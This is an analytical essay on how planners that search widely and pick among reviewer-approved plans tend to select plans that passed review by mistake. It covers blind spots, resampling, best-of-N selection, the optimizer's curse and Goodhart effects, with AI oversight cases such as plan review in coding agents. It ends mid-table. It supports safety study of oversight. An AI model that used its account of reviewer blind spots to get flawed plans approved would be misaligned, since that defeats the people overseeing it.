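# How choosing among approved plans selects for the reviewer's mistakes

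## Plan review and its false approvals

Several proposals for using capable AI systems safely separate planning from approval. One system, the planner, generates candidate plans. A reviewer, which may be a person, a team, a test suite or another AI model, approves or rejects each plan, and the planner may carry out only an approved one. Reviewers sometimes approve a plan that they would have rejected if they had understood it better. One such plan among hundreds of sound ones is a small risk if the planner picks at random. The risk is larger if the planner's way of choosing tends to favor that plan, and there are general reasons to suspect that this happens when a planner searches widely and picks the plan it ranks highest.

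Suppose a reviewer is checking a plan to supply a rural district with water from several thousand cheap wells with hand pumps. The cost, the schedule and the water on opening day are all in order, so the reviewer approves the plan. Nobody checks what happens in the tenth year. *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* (Smith, Lingas and Rahman, 2000) describes a similar real case. During the 1970s UNICEF worked with the country's Department of Public Health Engineering to install tube-wells, narrow pipes sunk into the groundwater, so that families could stop drinking pond water that gave their children gut infections. The planners wanted safe water and nobody tried to hide a danger, but standard water tests at the time did not cover arsenic, which was in the groundwater of many districts. Arsenic skin lesions typically take about ten years to appear. When the British Geological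 Survey took 2,022 water samples in 1998, 35% exceeded Bangladesh's legal limit for arsenic, and the survey estimated that about 21 million people were exposed.

### Where the separation comes from

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) is an influential statement of the idea for AI. Drexler contrasts it with the older picture of a single powerful agent that holds its own goals, plans in private and acts. In an open agency, people prompt generative models with a goal, the models produce many different plans, varied critics help select among them, and other systems carry out the steps within budgets and schedules. In a companion piece, *Role Architectures*, Drexler grants that the general pattern is not new and calls choice "a human function", which AI systems support with evaluation and explanation. If the reviewer only answers yes or no, the planner makes the final choice instead.

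Two details of Drexler's model affect what can go wrong. First, the system routinely discards most outputs, so it considers a great many plans for each one it uses. Second, arbitrarily capable AI systems could in principle fill any of the roles, so the architecture itself doesn't prevent the planner from being much more capable than the reviewer.

Commercial agents already work this way on a small scale. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes Plan Mode in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent shows its whole plan, and the user reviews, edits and approves it before the agent acts.

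### Two ways of missing a bad plan

A plan counts as bad if the reviewer would reject it after fully understanding its consequences. A plan that outsiders would hate is not bad in this sense if the reviewer would still approve it with that understanding. A false approval is a bad plan that passes review, and the false approval rate, α, is the chance that a bad plan passes. Much of the evidence on this rate comes from mathematics and programming, where the plan is a proposed solution and a bad plan is a wrong one.

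An α of 8% can have different causes. It may come from random error, where a tired or hurried reviewer has an 8% chance of overlooking the flaw in any given bad plan but would probably catch it on another day. A second independent look then cuts the rate to 8% of 8%, or 0.64%. Or it may come from a blind spot, where the reviewer always catches the flaws in 92 of every 100 bad plans but never looks for the kind of flaw in the other 8, such as the arsenic. The same reviewer will pass those 8 plans however many times they are reviewed.

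Repeated review can make a very poor reviewer very reliable if its errors are purely random, though it takes many looks. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a bound for a reviewer that wrongly accepts any invalid plan up to a third of the time, with independent errors at each look. A majority vote over an odd number of looks, at least 18 log(M/δ), keeps the chance of even one false acceptance in M decisions at or below δ. For 1,000 decisions and a δ of 1%, that comes to 209 looks per plan.

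AI reviewers often make the same mistakes as one another. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Iyengar's model gives each candidate its own fixed chance q of passing any single review. If every bad plan has q = 0.08, the errors are purely random. If 8% of bad plans have q = 1 and the rest have q = 0, the errors all come from blind spots, and voting changes nothing. Between these extremes, voting can make things worse, because a bad plan with q = 0.6 passes a single review 60% of the time but almost always passes a majority vote over many reviews.

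A different reviewer helps to the extent that its blind spots differ from the first reviewer's. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes an AI system for olympiad mathematics in which a false approval is the more serious error, because it ends the search on an invalid proof, while a false rejection only causes delay. In an audit, one reviewing model on its own accepted eight incorrect proofs, a rate of 4.5%. A differently trained version of the model, judging each proof eight times, rejected six of the eight, lowering the rate to 1.1%. A third version, also judging each proof eight times, rejected only two.

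### The chance of passing and the share that is bad

The false approval rate is the fraction of bad plans that the reviewer approves. Someone about to carry out an approved plan needs to know the fraction of approved plans that are bad. People easily confuse these fractions, which can differ greatly.

Let b be the fraction of proposals that are bad and τ the chance that a good plan passes. A proposal is both bad and approved with probability bα, and both good and approved with probability (1 − b)τ. Among approved plans, then,

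bad share = bα / (bα + (1 − b)τ)

Suppose the planner submits 1,000 proposals for the water supply, and 100 of them are bad. The reviewer approves 8 of the bad ones (α = 8%) and 792 of the 900 good ones (τ = 88%), so the bad share of the 800 approved plans is 1%. The planner's search power N, the number of candidates it looks through, is 1,000 if one counts proposals and 800 if one counts approved plans.

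The bad share depends on what the planner submits as well as on the reviewer. With the same α and τ throughout, it varies like this:

| Bad plans among 1,000 proposals | Bad plans approved | Good plans approved | Bad share among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 871.2 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 8 | 792 | 1% |
| 500 | 40 | 440 | 8.3% |
| 900 | 72 | 88 | 45% |

Dividing the bad share by b gives α/s, where s is the overall approval rate. This ratio measures how much review reduces the share of bad plans. In the running example it is 0.08/0.8, or a tenth, so bad plans fall from 10% of proposals to 1% of approved plans.

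Measuring α directly requires planting cases known to be bad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such an experiment. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers caught it, so α was about 86%; an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, for an α of 11%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were working in a test environment with no project of their own at stake, and a single command is much shorter than a plan, so the 86% does not apply to plan review.

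According to the same page, people in ordinary use approve 97% of permission requests and reject 39% of plans. These overall rates determine neither α nor the bad share. Approving 97% of commands is sensible if nearly all of them are harmless. But if the testers' 86% also held for ordinary users, α/s would be about 0.89, and dangerous commands would be almost as common among approved commands as among proposed ones. The 39% might mean that people read plans more carefully than commands, or only that plans more often need changing.

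*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures the bad share rather than α. Human experts re-examined solutions to mathematics problems that an automatic checker had passed, and even in the easiest group of problems 28% of the passing solutions were false. A checker that is quite good or one that is rather poor could produce that share, depending on how many attempts are wrong. If correct solutions always pass, as the paper assumes, a bad share of 28% implies an α of about 39% when half of all attempts are wrong, but only about 10% when four in five are. The measured share also depends on who re-examines the solutions, since two AI judges put it at 12% and 7% for the same group.

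### The argument in five premises

The worry about choosing among approved plans comes apart into five claims:

1. Some bad plans pass review.
2. The planner does not choose among the approved plans at random.
3. Its choice leans towards plans that passed by mistake.
4. More search strengthens that lean.
5. Review does not improve fast enough to offset it.

If all five hold, the chance that the chosen plan is bad rises as the planner searches more, and it can far exceed the share of approved plans that are bad.

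Few people would dispute the first. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with AI agents on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Taking part in the planning and execution did not help them judge how far to trust the outcome. He and colleagues suggest that this may be because plausible plans can mislead users into trusting an agent that is wrong. In a smaller study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people accepted or rejected an AI model's plans for a robot moving balls between rooms. Half the plans were wrong, and participants judged 1.52 out of 2 correctly on average. That score combines wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, so we can't calculate α from it, but it shows that people make mistakes even on a toy puzzle with far less to check than a water supply.

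The second premise holds for almost any useful planner, which ranks the approved plans by its own score, such as cost, speed or expected benefit, and picks the top one. Random choice is still a useful baseline because it removes the effect of search power. Iyengar shows that if error rates are fixed and candidates are drawn independently, the chance that a randomly chosen approved plan is correct, given that at least one plan passed, doesn't depend on the number of candidates. In the running example, that chance stays at 99%.

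The third matters most. Suppose each of the 8 bad plans is ten times as likely to come out on top as each of the 792 good ones. The chance of carrying out a bad plan is then 80/872, or about 9%, and if the factor is 99 it is one half. Bad plans could also be less likely to come out on top than good ones, depending on how the planner ranks them. A planner that ranks water projects by cost will tend to favour one that leaves out arsenic testing, since testing costs money. A planner that ranks them by the health of the users after twenty years, and predicts it well, will put the same project at the bottom, and its top choice is then safer than a random pick.

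Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* is an early general argument for the third and fourth premises. It combines Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, with the optimizer's curse, that the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated. An AI system that maximizes a flawed measure will tend to pick options whose measured value exceeds their true value, and a wider search finds more of them. Yudkowsky admits that nobody has yet written out the exact conditions convincingly, and gives a case where the damage is mild. If two quantities follow a normal distribution and correlate positively, picking the highest value of one is still the best way to get a high value of the other. Yudkowsky's system also maximizes the flawed measure itself, whereas a planner behind a yes-or-no reviewer ranks plans by a separate score, so applying the argument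 to plan review requires showing that this score is high where the reviewer errs. Wide search may also do harm through extremal Goodhart, when it reaches plans unlike any on which the reviewer was tested.

For the fifth premise, the running example shows roughly what keeping up would take. If search has made each bad plan ten times as likely to win as each good one, α has to fall from 8% to 0.8% to bring the chance of a bad choice back to 1%. Varied and independent critics of the kind Drexler has in mind might achieve that reduction for some flaws, but repeated reviews by the same reviewer would achieve it only for random errors.

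None of the five premises requires the planner to intend to deceive anyone. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a genie granting wishes, which can find the loophole in a wish without being evil, just by looking for very high values of the wrong quantity. A planner that knew the reviewer's blind spots and aimed for them would be more dangerous, but the argument doesn't need that stronger assumption.

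## Taking whatever passes: when more search raises the bad share

The simplest planner does not rank proposals. It either carries out the first one the reviewer approves or collects a batch and picks at random among the approved ones. This planner is the baseline for planners that do rank, and many AI systems work roughly this way. Researchers call the method resampling. For example, a language model writes programs until one passes the tests, and the system submits that program. In this section, N is the number of proposals, including rejected ones.

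### One problem

Iyengar derives the exact chance that such a planner ends up with a good plan. Let a be the chance that a proposal is good and passes, which is (1 − b)τ in the notation of the previous section. As before, s is the overall approval rate, (1 − b)τ + bα. If the planner draws N proposals for one problem, each independently and from the same source, then

chance of a good plan = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

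The reviewer rejects any one proposal with probability 1 − s and all N of them with probability (1 − s)^N, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. If none passes, the planner has nothing to carry out, which Iyengar counts as a failure. The fraction a/s is the share of approved plans that are good, or one minus the bad share, and it doesn't depend on N.

To see why, suppose a planner that stops at the first approval has its first 40 proposals rejected. It draws the 41st afresh from the same source, so if that one passes, it is good with probability a/s, just as the first would have been. A planner that collects all N proposals and then picks at random among the approved ones does equally well. Iyengar proves this by giving every proposal a random arrival time, which makes picking at random among the approved plans the same as taking the one that arrived earliest. Stopping at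 the first approval is therefore no worse, and the planner can skip the remaining proposals.

In the running example, where 10% of proposals are bad, α is 8% and τ is 88%, a is 0.792 and s is 0.8. The planner gets a good plan 79.2% of the time with one proposal, 95.0% with two and 98.2% with three. This chance never exceeds a/s, which is 99%, however long the planner searches. The chance of carrying out a bad plan also rises, from 0.8% with one proposal towards 1%, but only because the planner is less likely to end up with no approved plan.

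How soon a planner reaches the ceiling depends on the false approval rate, α. Iyengar shows that with N proposals, false approvals lower the chance of success by at most N times the average α. With ten proposals and an α of 0.01%, the loss is at most a tenth of a percentage point, so the reviewer is almost as good as a perfect one. False approvals start to matter on hard problems once N gets near 1/α.

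The formula holds for both random errors and blind spots because the reviewer judges each plan only once. It also assumes that proposals are independent, so it doesn't cover a planner that submits many near-copies of one plan, resubmits the same plan until it passes, or adjusts its proposals to earlier verdicts.

### Many problems of unequal difficulty

Planners usually have several problems to solve, some much harder than others. Suppose a planner has to find a water supply for each of 1,000 districts. In 500 easy districts, half of its proposals are good. In the other 500, where the groundwater contains arsenic and the rivers run dry in summer, only one proposal in a thousand is good. In every district, the reviewer passes all the good proposals and 2% of the bad ones. The planner makes up to N proposals per district and takes the first that passes.

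| Attempts allowed per district | Districts with a plan | Good plans | Bad plans | Bad share among chosen plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 265 | 250 | 15 | 6% |
| 10 | 595 | 494 | 101 | 17% |
| 100 | 940 | 511 | 429 | 46% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 514 | 486 | 49% |

However long the search runs, about 2% of approved plans are bad in the easy districts and about 95% in the hard ones. More search raises the overall bad share by changing the mix of districts with approved plans. Nearly all the easy districts have a plan after a few attempts, so almost every plan approved after that is for a hard district. Raising the limit from 10 attempts to 100 adds 17 good plans and 328 bad ones.

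The number of attempts it took to get a plan approved is therefore evidence of whether the plan is bad. A plan that passes on the first attempt has a 6% chance of being bad. After five rejections in a row, the district is almost certainly a hard one, and a plan that passes on the sixth attempt has a 55% chance of being bad. On the tenth attempt, the chance is 91%. A reviewer who sees the plan but not the rejected proposals before it doesn't have this evidence.

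Rao and colleagues prove a similar result for a continuous range of difficulties. They treat every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely and look at problems where the first passing answer comes at attempt N. The expected bad share among those answers rises strictly with N. They also argue that this share tends to 100% as N grows, which requires some problems on which the planner practically never succeeds. In the districts, it levels off at 95% because even a hard district has one good proposal in a thousand.

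Real sets of problems can vary widely in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark in 27% of attempts on average. If the problems were all equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model helps less than one might hope, since models tend to fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another small model, Gemma-7B, have a correlation of 0.80 across problems.

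More search doesn't always raise the bad share, though. It does so in the districts because the problems with a low approval rate also have a high bad share. If the districts differ in their reviewers instead, the effect can reverse. Say 10% of proposals are good in every district, but half the districts have a strict reviewer who catches every bad plan and the other half have a lax one who passes 50% of them. The lax reviewers approve something almost at once, and 82% of what they approve is bad. With one attempt per district, the bad share among chosen plans is 69%. It drops to 50% with up to ten attempts and to 41% with no limit, because more of the strict districts find a plan their reviewer approves.

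In practice, a reviewer's strictness probably varies with the difficulty of the problem. Iyengar found that an AI reviewer of software patches was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones, which would slow the rise in the bad share. The rise would be steeper if the reviewer understood hard problems less well and so passed more bad plans for them.

### Programs that pass their tests

The effect also appears in real programs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with a few tests per task. Extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many hidden tests. The original tests served as the reviewer, and a program that passed them but failed the extended tests counted as a false approval. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's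 program also cut off their decimals, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. A test suite like this gives the same program the same verdict every time, so all its errors are blind spots.

Stroebl and colleagues had at least 200 programs per task from each model for HumanEval+, and at least 50 for MBPP+. The original tests were weak on many tasks. On 70 of 150 tasks in HumanEval+ and 128 of 321 in MBPP+, more than 10% of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

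Stroebl and colleagues then let two Llama 3.1 and two Code Llama models make up to 200 attempts at each HumanEval task and returned the first program that passed. To average out luck, they repeated this 1,000 times with the programs in a different order. False approvals became more common with more attempts. Their explanation is the same as for the districts: a model tends to solve a task either nearly always or hardly ever, and late approvals come mostly from the hard tasks. The increase was steep for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and much gentler for the Code Llama models, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

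For the smallest Llama, they summarize the data in a model with two kinds of task. In 58% of tasks, 87% of the programs are right, and in the other 42%, only 13% are. The tests pass every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The bad share among returned programs would then be 16% with a single attempt and 28% with no limit on attempts. The rise is smaller than in the districts, mainly because some programs are right even on the hard tasks.

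Whether 28% is too much depends on how much harm an error does. Stroebl and colleagues valued each correct program at 1, subtracted a penalty for each false approval, and ignored computing time. Returning no program scored zero. With no penalty for errors, more attempts never made the result worse. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. When the penalty was large enough, the best limit was zero attempts.

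Another attempt is worth making only if a plan that passes on it would have less than a 1/(1 + c) chance of being bad. That threshold is 20% when c = 4. In the districts, the chance is 15% on the third attempt and 25% on the fourth, so the planner should stop after three. If one poisoned district outweighs more than about 17 good water supplies, even the first attempt isn't worth making with this reviewer.

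### Answers that experts graded

Rao and colleagues tested their prediction with the grading experiment from the previous section. The language model Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight answers to each problem, and an automatic checker compared each answer's final result with a reference. The researchers sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a passing and a failing answer. Three people with PhDs in mathematics then graded 100 passing answers from each group, without knowing which group an answer came from.

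The share of wrong answers rose from 28% for problems that needed two attempts to 35% for those that needed three or four and 49% for those that needed five to eight. With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is about three standard errors. The two AI judges found far fewer errors, but their shares also roughly doubled, to 24% and 13%. The groups exclude problems that the model got right on both of its first two attempts, so the 28% already leaves out many of the easiest ones.

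This experiment doesn't show how much of the rise comes from the mix of problems. Rao and colleagues assume in their proof that the checker passes the same fraction of wrong answers on every problem. If it passes a larger fraction on hard problems, the bad share would rise for that reason too.

"Wrong" also means something different here than it does for programs. The checker looks only at the final result, so a false approval is usually a correct number with broken reasoning behind it. In one of the paper's examples, a model's solution turns into strings of unrelated words before ending on the expected 2.414. This counts as a bad plan if the reviewer would reject the answer after reading it properly. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a Microsoft report, finds the same kind of error across several models and sets of problems, and drawing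 more samples doesn't fix it.

Open research problems are like the hard districts, since most attempts at them fail. In a 2026 study, an AI system based on Google's Gemini worked on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that an AI screen filtered the solutions before human experts graded the rest. The experts classed 13 problems as addressed. Five of the solutions seemed new, and the other eight were existing solutions that the system had found in the literature. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, counts four open problems as solved.

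With so few correct solutions, the screen would have to be extremely accurate to make expert grading unnecessary. Suppose the system had submitted one solution per problem and 13 of the 700 were right. A screen that passed all 13 and 5% of the wrong ones would have sent the experts 34 wrong solutions along with the 13 right ones, a bad share of 72%. Even if the screen passed only 1% of the wrong solutions (α = 1%), about a third of the approved solutions would be wrong.

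A much larger case followed in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that an internal model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The false approval rate of such a checker is practically zero if the formal statement matches the original problem. The other manuscripts depended on less reliable checks. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors within 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and, according to Liu, revised another fourteen within days. Leech and colleagues point out that such repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics.

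Liu also describes OSVerify, a checking system that Liu's collaborators helped build, in which one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and another tests whether they are real. In eleven of the OpenAI preprints, it found mistakes that the first reviewer, OpenAI's own model, had missed. Liu presents these as selected cases, so the bad share for the whole release can't be calculated from them.

### Stronger generators

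A more capable generator produces more good plans, which lowers the bad share, but its bad plans may also be harder to spot, which raises it. Two of the papers seem to disagree about the outcome. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produce false positives at higher rates. Iyengar, using programs they had released, found that the false positive rate rises with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models. Iyengar nevertheless presents this as a replication of the earlier result.

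The papers use the same term for different fractions. Stroebl and colleagues look at the programs that passed and ask how many of them are wrong, which is the bad share among approved plans. Iyengar looks at the wrong programs and asks how many of them pass, which is α. Both can be right, because of how the two are related:

bad plans per good plan among those approved = (b/(1 − b)) × (α/τ)

Suppose a weak model writes 10% of its programs correctly, a strong one writes 90% correctly, and all correct programs pass. The weak model writes nine bad programs for every good one, and the strong model writes one bad program for every nine good ones, so the ratio of bad to good is 81 times lower. If α, the fraction of bad programs that pass, rises from 1.5% to 31%, it offsets that gain by a factor of about 21. The bad share among approved programs still falls, from 12% to 3%.

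This also limits how far searching can make up for a model's weakness. Resampling cannot raise a weak model's success rate above a/s, so it can never catch up with a strong model whose first attempt is right more often than that. Stroebl and colleagues found that many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o on HumanEval+, even with unlimited computing power.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models' mistakes also pass more often than weaker models' mistakes when AI models do the reviewing instead of tests. Its explanation is that weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice. A strong model that overlooks a case early on tends to build a consistent argument on the mistake, so the result reads like a correct solution.

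The stronger model is therefore more dangerous on problems that neither model can solve. Any approved program is bad, whichever model wrote it, but the strong model gets one approved much sooner. If the average rates of 1.5% and 31% applied to such a problem, ten attempts would produce a false approval 14% of the time with the weak model and 98% of the time with the strong one. So a planner with a strong generator has more to gain from giving up early on problems it can't solve, although its bad share over all problems may be lower.

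Part of this problem can be fixed when the reviewer gives scores instead of a yes or no. Iyengar compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 on mathematics problems, using 19 reward models, which are AI models that rate answers. With the same passing score for both sizes, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19. Iyengar then set the passing score separately for each size, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The larger model's wrong answers then passed more often under only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. A fixed set of tests has no passing score to adjust. Iyengar advises measuring the reviewer's error rates again whenever the generator changes.

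## The optimizer's curse: choosing by estimate selects errors

Many reviewers can score a plan as well as pass or fail it. An engineer can score each water project, and many AI reviewers produce a number that is compared with a passing mark to reach a verdict. A planner can use these scores to choose among N proposals, carrying out the one with the highest score if that score is above the passing mark. This is best-of-N selection, where N again counts all proposals, including rejected ones.

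Picking the top-rated plan often gives better results than picking at random among the approved ones, because it uses more of the reviewer's knowledge. But the highest of many ratings is usually an overestimate, and with some kinds of error the choice gets worse as N grows.

### Why the highest rating is usually too high

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about companies that pay analysts to compare investments. A $50,000 analysis gives a rough estimate of each option's value, and the option's true value is what analysts would find with unlimited time and money. Similarly, a plan's true value is the rating the reviewer would give it after fully understanding its consequences.

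Suppose the ratings are unbiased, so that if many equally careful reviewers rated the same plan, their ratings would average out to its true value. If a planner picks a plan without looking at the ratings, its rating will be right on average, but if the planner picks the plan with the highest rating, that rating will tend to be too high. For example, suppose three plans are all worth exactly 0, and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three ratings averages 0.85, so a planner who picks the highest-rated plan expects 0.85 on average and gets 0.

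This expected disappointment grows with the number of equally good plans, but more and more slowly. It is 0.56 standard deviations with two plans, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for 30 plans. The disappointment reaches 2.5 with 100 plans and 3.2 with 1,000.

The general result holds even when the errors are not normally distributed and the plans differ in value. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves it in a few lines by comparing the highest-rated plan, which the planner chooses, with the plan that is truly best.

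- The chosen plan's rating minus its own true value is at least its rating minus the best plan's true value, since no plan is worth more than the best one.
- The chosen plan's rating minus the best plan's true value is at least the best plan's rating minus the best plan's true value, since no plan has a higher rating than the chosen one.

The ratings don't affect which plan is truly best, so that plan's rating is right on average. The chosen plan is rated at least as high but is truly no better, so on average its rating is at or above its true value.

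Plans of equal value are in a sense the worst case, because even perfect ratings couldn't separate them. When the true values are further apart, the planner picks the best plan more often and the disappointment shrinks. Suppose three plans are worth −1, 0 and 1, with the same errors as before. The planner picks the best one 73% of the time, and the chosen plan's rating is too high by 0.54 on average. If the plans are worth −2, 0 and 2, the figures are 92% and 0.21. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The disappointments in the original paper were much smaller, such as 0.22 instead of 0.54, because of a simulation error.

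Errors that affect all the plans equally don't change the ranking. If several plans for developing an oil field depend on the same estimate of how much oil it holds, a mistake in that estimate makes them all look better or worse together. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with an analyst who rates each of two equally good options too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one rating is too high 75% of the time, and the planner picks that option. If the errors are always the same, the chosen rating is too high only half the time, and the curse disappears. An error in the district's population might affect all the water projects equally, but overlooking arsenic raises the rating of wells and not of rainwater tanks.

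### Overrated plans can still be good

An overestimated plan can still be good. Suppose the true values of the proposals follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer's errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the true values. A plan's rating is its true value plus the reviewer's error. A plan is bad if its true value is below 0, and it passes if its rating is above 1. Half of all proposals are then bad, and the reviewer passes about 6% of the bad ones and 42% of the good ones.

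On average, half of any rating is value and half is error. A plan rated 4 therefore has an expected true value of 2, and the reviewer has overestimated it by 2 on average. But its true value varies around 2 with a standard deviation of only 0.71, so the chance that the plan is bad, with a true value below 0, is 0.2%. That chance is 24% for a plan rated exactly 1, which has an expected value of 0.5, and 12% for the average approved plan. Reviewers therefore overestimate higher-rated plans more on average, but those plans are also less likely to be bad.

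More search makes both effects stronger:

| Proposals rated (N) | Average rating of the top plan | Its average true value | Chance that it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1% |

The table leaves out the passing mark, which the top-rated plan almost always clears once N is 20 or more. The chance in the last column is exactly 1/(N + 1). In this symmetric case, a plan's chance of being bad equals the fraction of all proposals that would be rated higher, and that fraction averages 1/(N + 1) for the top-rated of N plans.

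This is the mild case in *Goodhart's Curse*, where the highest-rated option is still the best choice. Yudkowsky credits this case to Scott Garrabrant. The same conclusion holds with a less accurate reviewer, though search helps more slowly. If the errors are three times as large as the differences in value, the top-rated plan out of 1,000 is bad about 14% of the time, compared with 50% for all proposals.

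In this model, the third premise of the argument about approved plans is false. The planner is less likely to choose a plan that passed by mistake, because most such plans barely passed. The top-rated plan is likely to be a false approval only if something else is wrong with the errors.

### When some ratings are less reliable than others

One way this can happen is that the reviewer understands some plans much less well than others. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are unbiased, but the highest one belongs to a losing action about 90% of the time, because the highest of the five uncertain estimates averages $96 and the highest of the five reliable ones averages only about $12.

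Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a rating as evidence about the true value and combine it with what one knew beforehand. This prior knowledge takes the form of a distribution of true values among plans of this kind. If values and errors are both normal, the best estimate of a plan's true value is

corrected rating = w × rating + (1 − w) × prior mean, with w = v²/(v² + e²)

Here v is the standard deviation of the true values, and e is the standard deviation of the error in this rating. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each rating towards the prior mean, and it pulls unreliable ratings furthest. In the example where true values and errors have equal standard deviations, w is one half, and a rating of 4 shrinks to 2. For the ten actions, suppose the planner knows that such actions are worth $0 on average, with a standard deviation of $20. A reliable estimate of $12 then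 stays at about $12, while an unreliable estimate of $96 shrinks to less than $4, so the planner now picks one of the actions worth $10.

The correction removes the disappointment because the planner chooses by rating, without knowing the plans' true values. An unbiased rating is right on average across the ratings that a plan of a given value might get, but this doesn't make it right on average across the plans that get a given rating. A corrected rating is, so it is also right on average for the chosen plan. When all ratings are equally reliable, shrinking them doesn't change their order, so the planner picks the same plan but expects less from it. The correction changes the choice only when some ratings are more reliable than others.

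Yudkowsky objects that the remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect knowledge of how large the errors are. If either is seriously wrong somewhere, a wide enough search will find the plans that benefit from the mistake. In the normal example, a flaw that affects 1% of the proposals is enough. Suppose that these proposals rely on an unfamiliar technology, and that the reviewer's errors on them have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1. Nobody knows this, so the planner halves all the ratings as before. It expects fewer than one in 100,000 of the plans rated above 6 to be bad. In fact, about 37% of them are bad, and more than 99% rely on the unfamiliar technology.

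The mistake hardly matters in a short search. The top plan out of 10 is bad about 10% of the time, compared with 9% if all the errors had the size that the planner assumes. With 100 proposals, the top plan is bad 9% of the time instead of 1%. With 1,000, it is bad 31% of the time instead of 0.1%, so a planner that looks at 1,000 proposals picks a bad plan about three times as often as one that looks at 10.

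Defenders of the correction can reply that this planner used the wrong prior. A planner that allowed for a 1% chance of a very unreliable rating would calculate that a rating of 6 is probably one of the unreliable ones, and that the plan's expected value is about 0.5. A plan rated 4 has an expected value of about 1.8, so the planner would choose it instead. On this view, any error left after a proper correction is ordinary ignorance. Nobody could have predicted its direction, because the correction would already account for any known bias.

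The reply is mathematically sound, but it leaves open where the 1% and the 5 come from. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that the correction only produces new estimates with the same problem. Another says that it isn't obvious which prior to use. A hierarchical model partly solves this by learning the prior from the ratings themselves, treating the mean and spread of the true values as additional unknowns. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used such a model, as did a similar paper a year later. This approach works where there are many ratings, but it works least well in the far tail, where ratings are few and where a wide search ends up.

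Another reply is to review the top-rated plan again. In the normal example, a second independent rating of a plan rated 4 averages 2, which exposes the overestimate without requiring a prior. But if the first rating was too high because of a blind spot, the second will also be 4.

### Errors with heavier tails than values

In the example with the unfamiliar technology, most errors are small and a few are very large, so their distribution has a heavier tail than the normal distribution. Thomas and Kwa, in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, model the rating as the true value plus an independent error. They work out the average true value of plans rated above a threshold as that threshold rises without limit.

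The answer depends on whether value or error reaches extremes more easily. With normal distributions, each further step from the mean gets rapidly harder. Among values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least 5 above it. A very high sum therefore most likely combines a fairly high value with a fairly high error. With heavy tails, further steps get relatively easier, and a very high sum most likely comes almost entirely from either value or error. If errors have the heavier tail, it comes mostly from error.

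*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how the result of selection depends on the tails of the errors and the values, assuming the two are independent. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of the selected plans returns to the average of all proposals if the errors are heavy-tailed and the tail of the values is sufficiently lighter. It grows without limit if the values have no upper limit and the tail of the errors falls off faster than any exponential, as that of a normal distribution does.

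To see the difference, we can redo the earlier example with errors from a heavier-tailed distribution, a Student's t with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to keep the standard deviation at 1. Most errors are now smaller than before, and a few are much larger.

| Rating | Chance that the plan is bad, normal errors | Chance that the plan is bad, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 12% |
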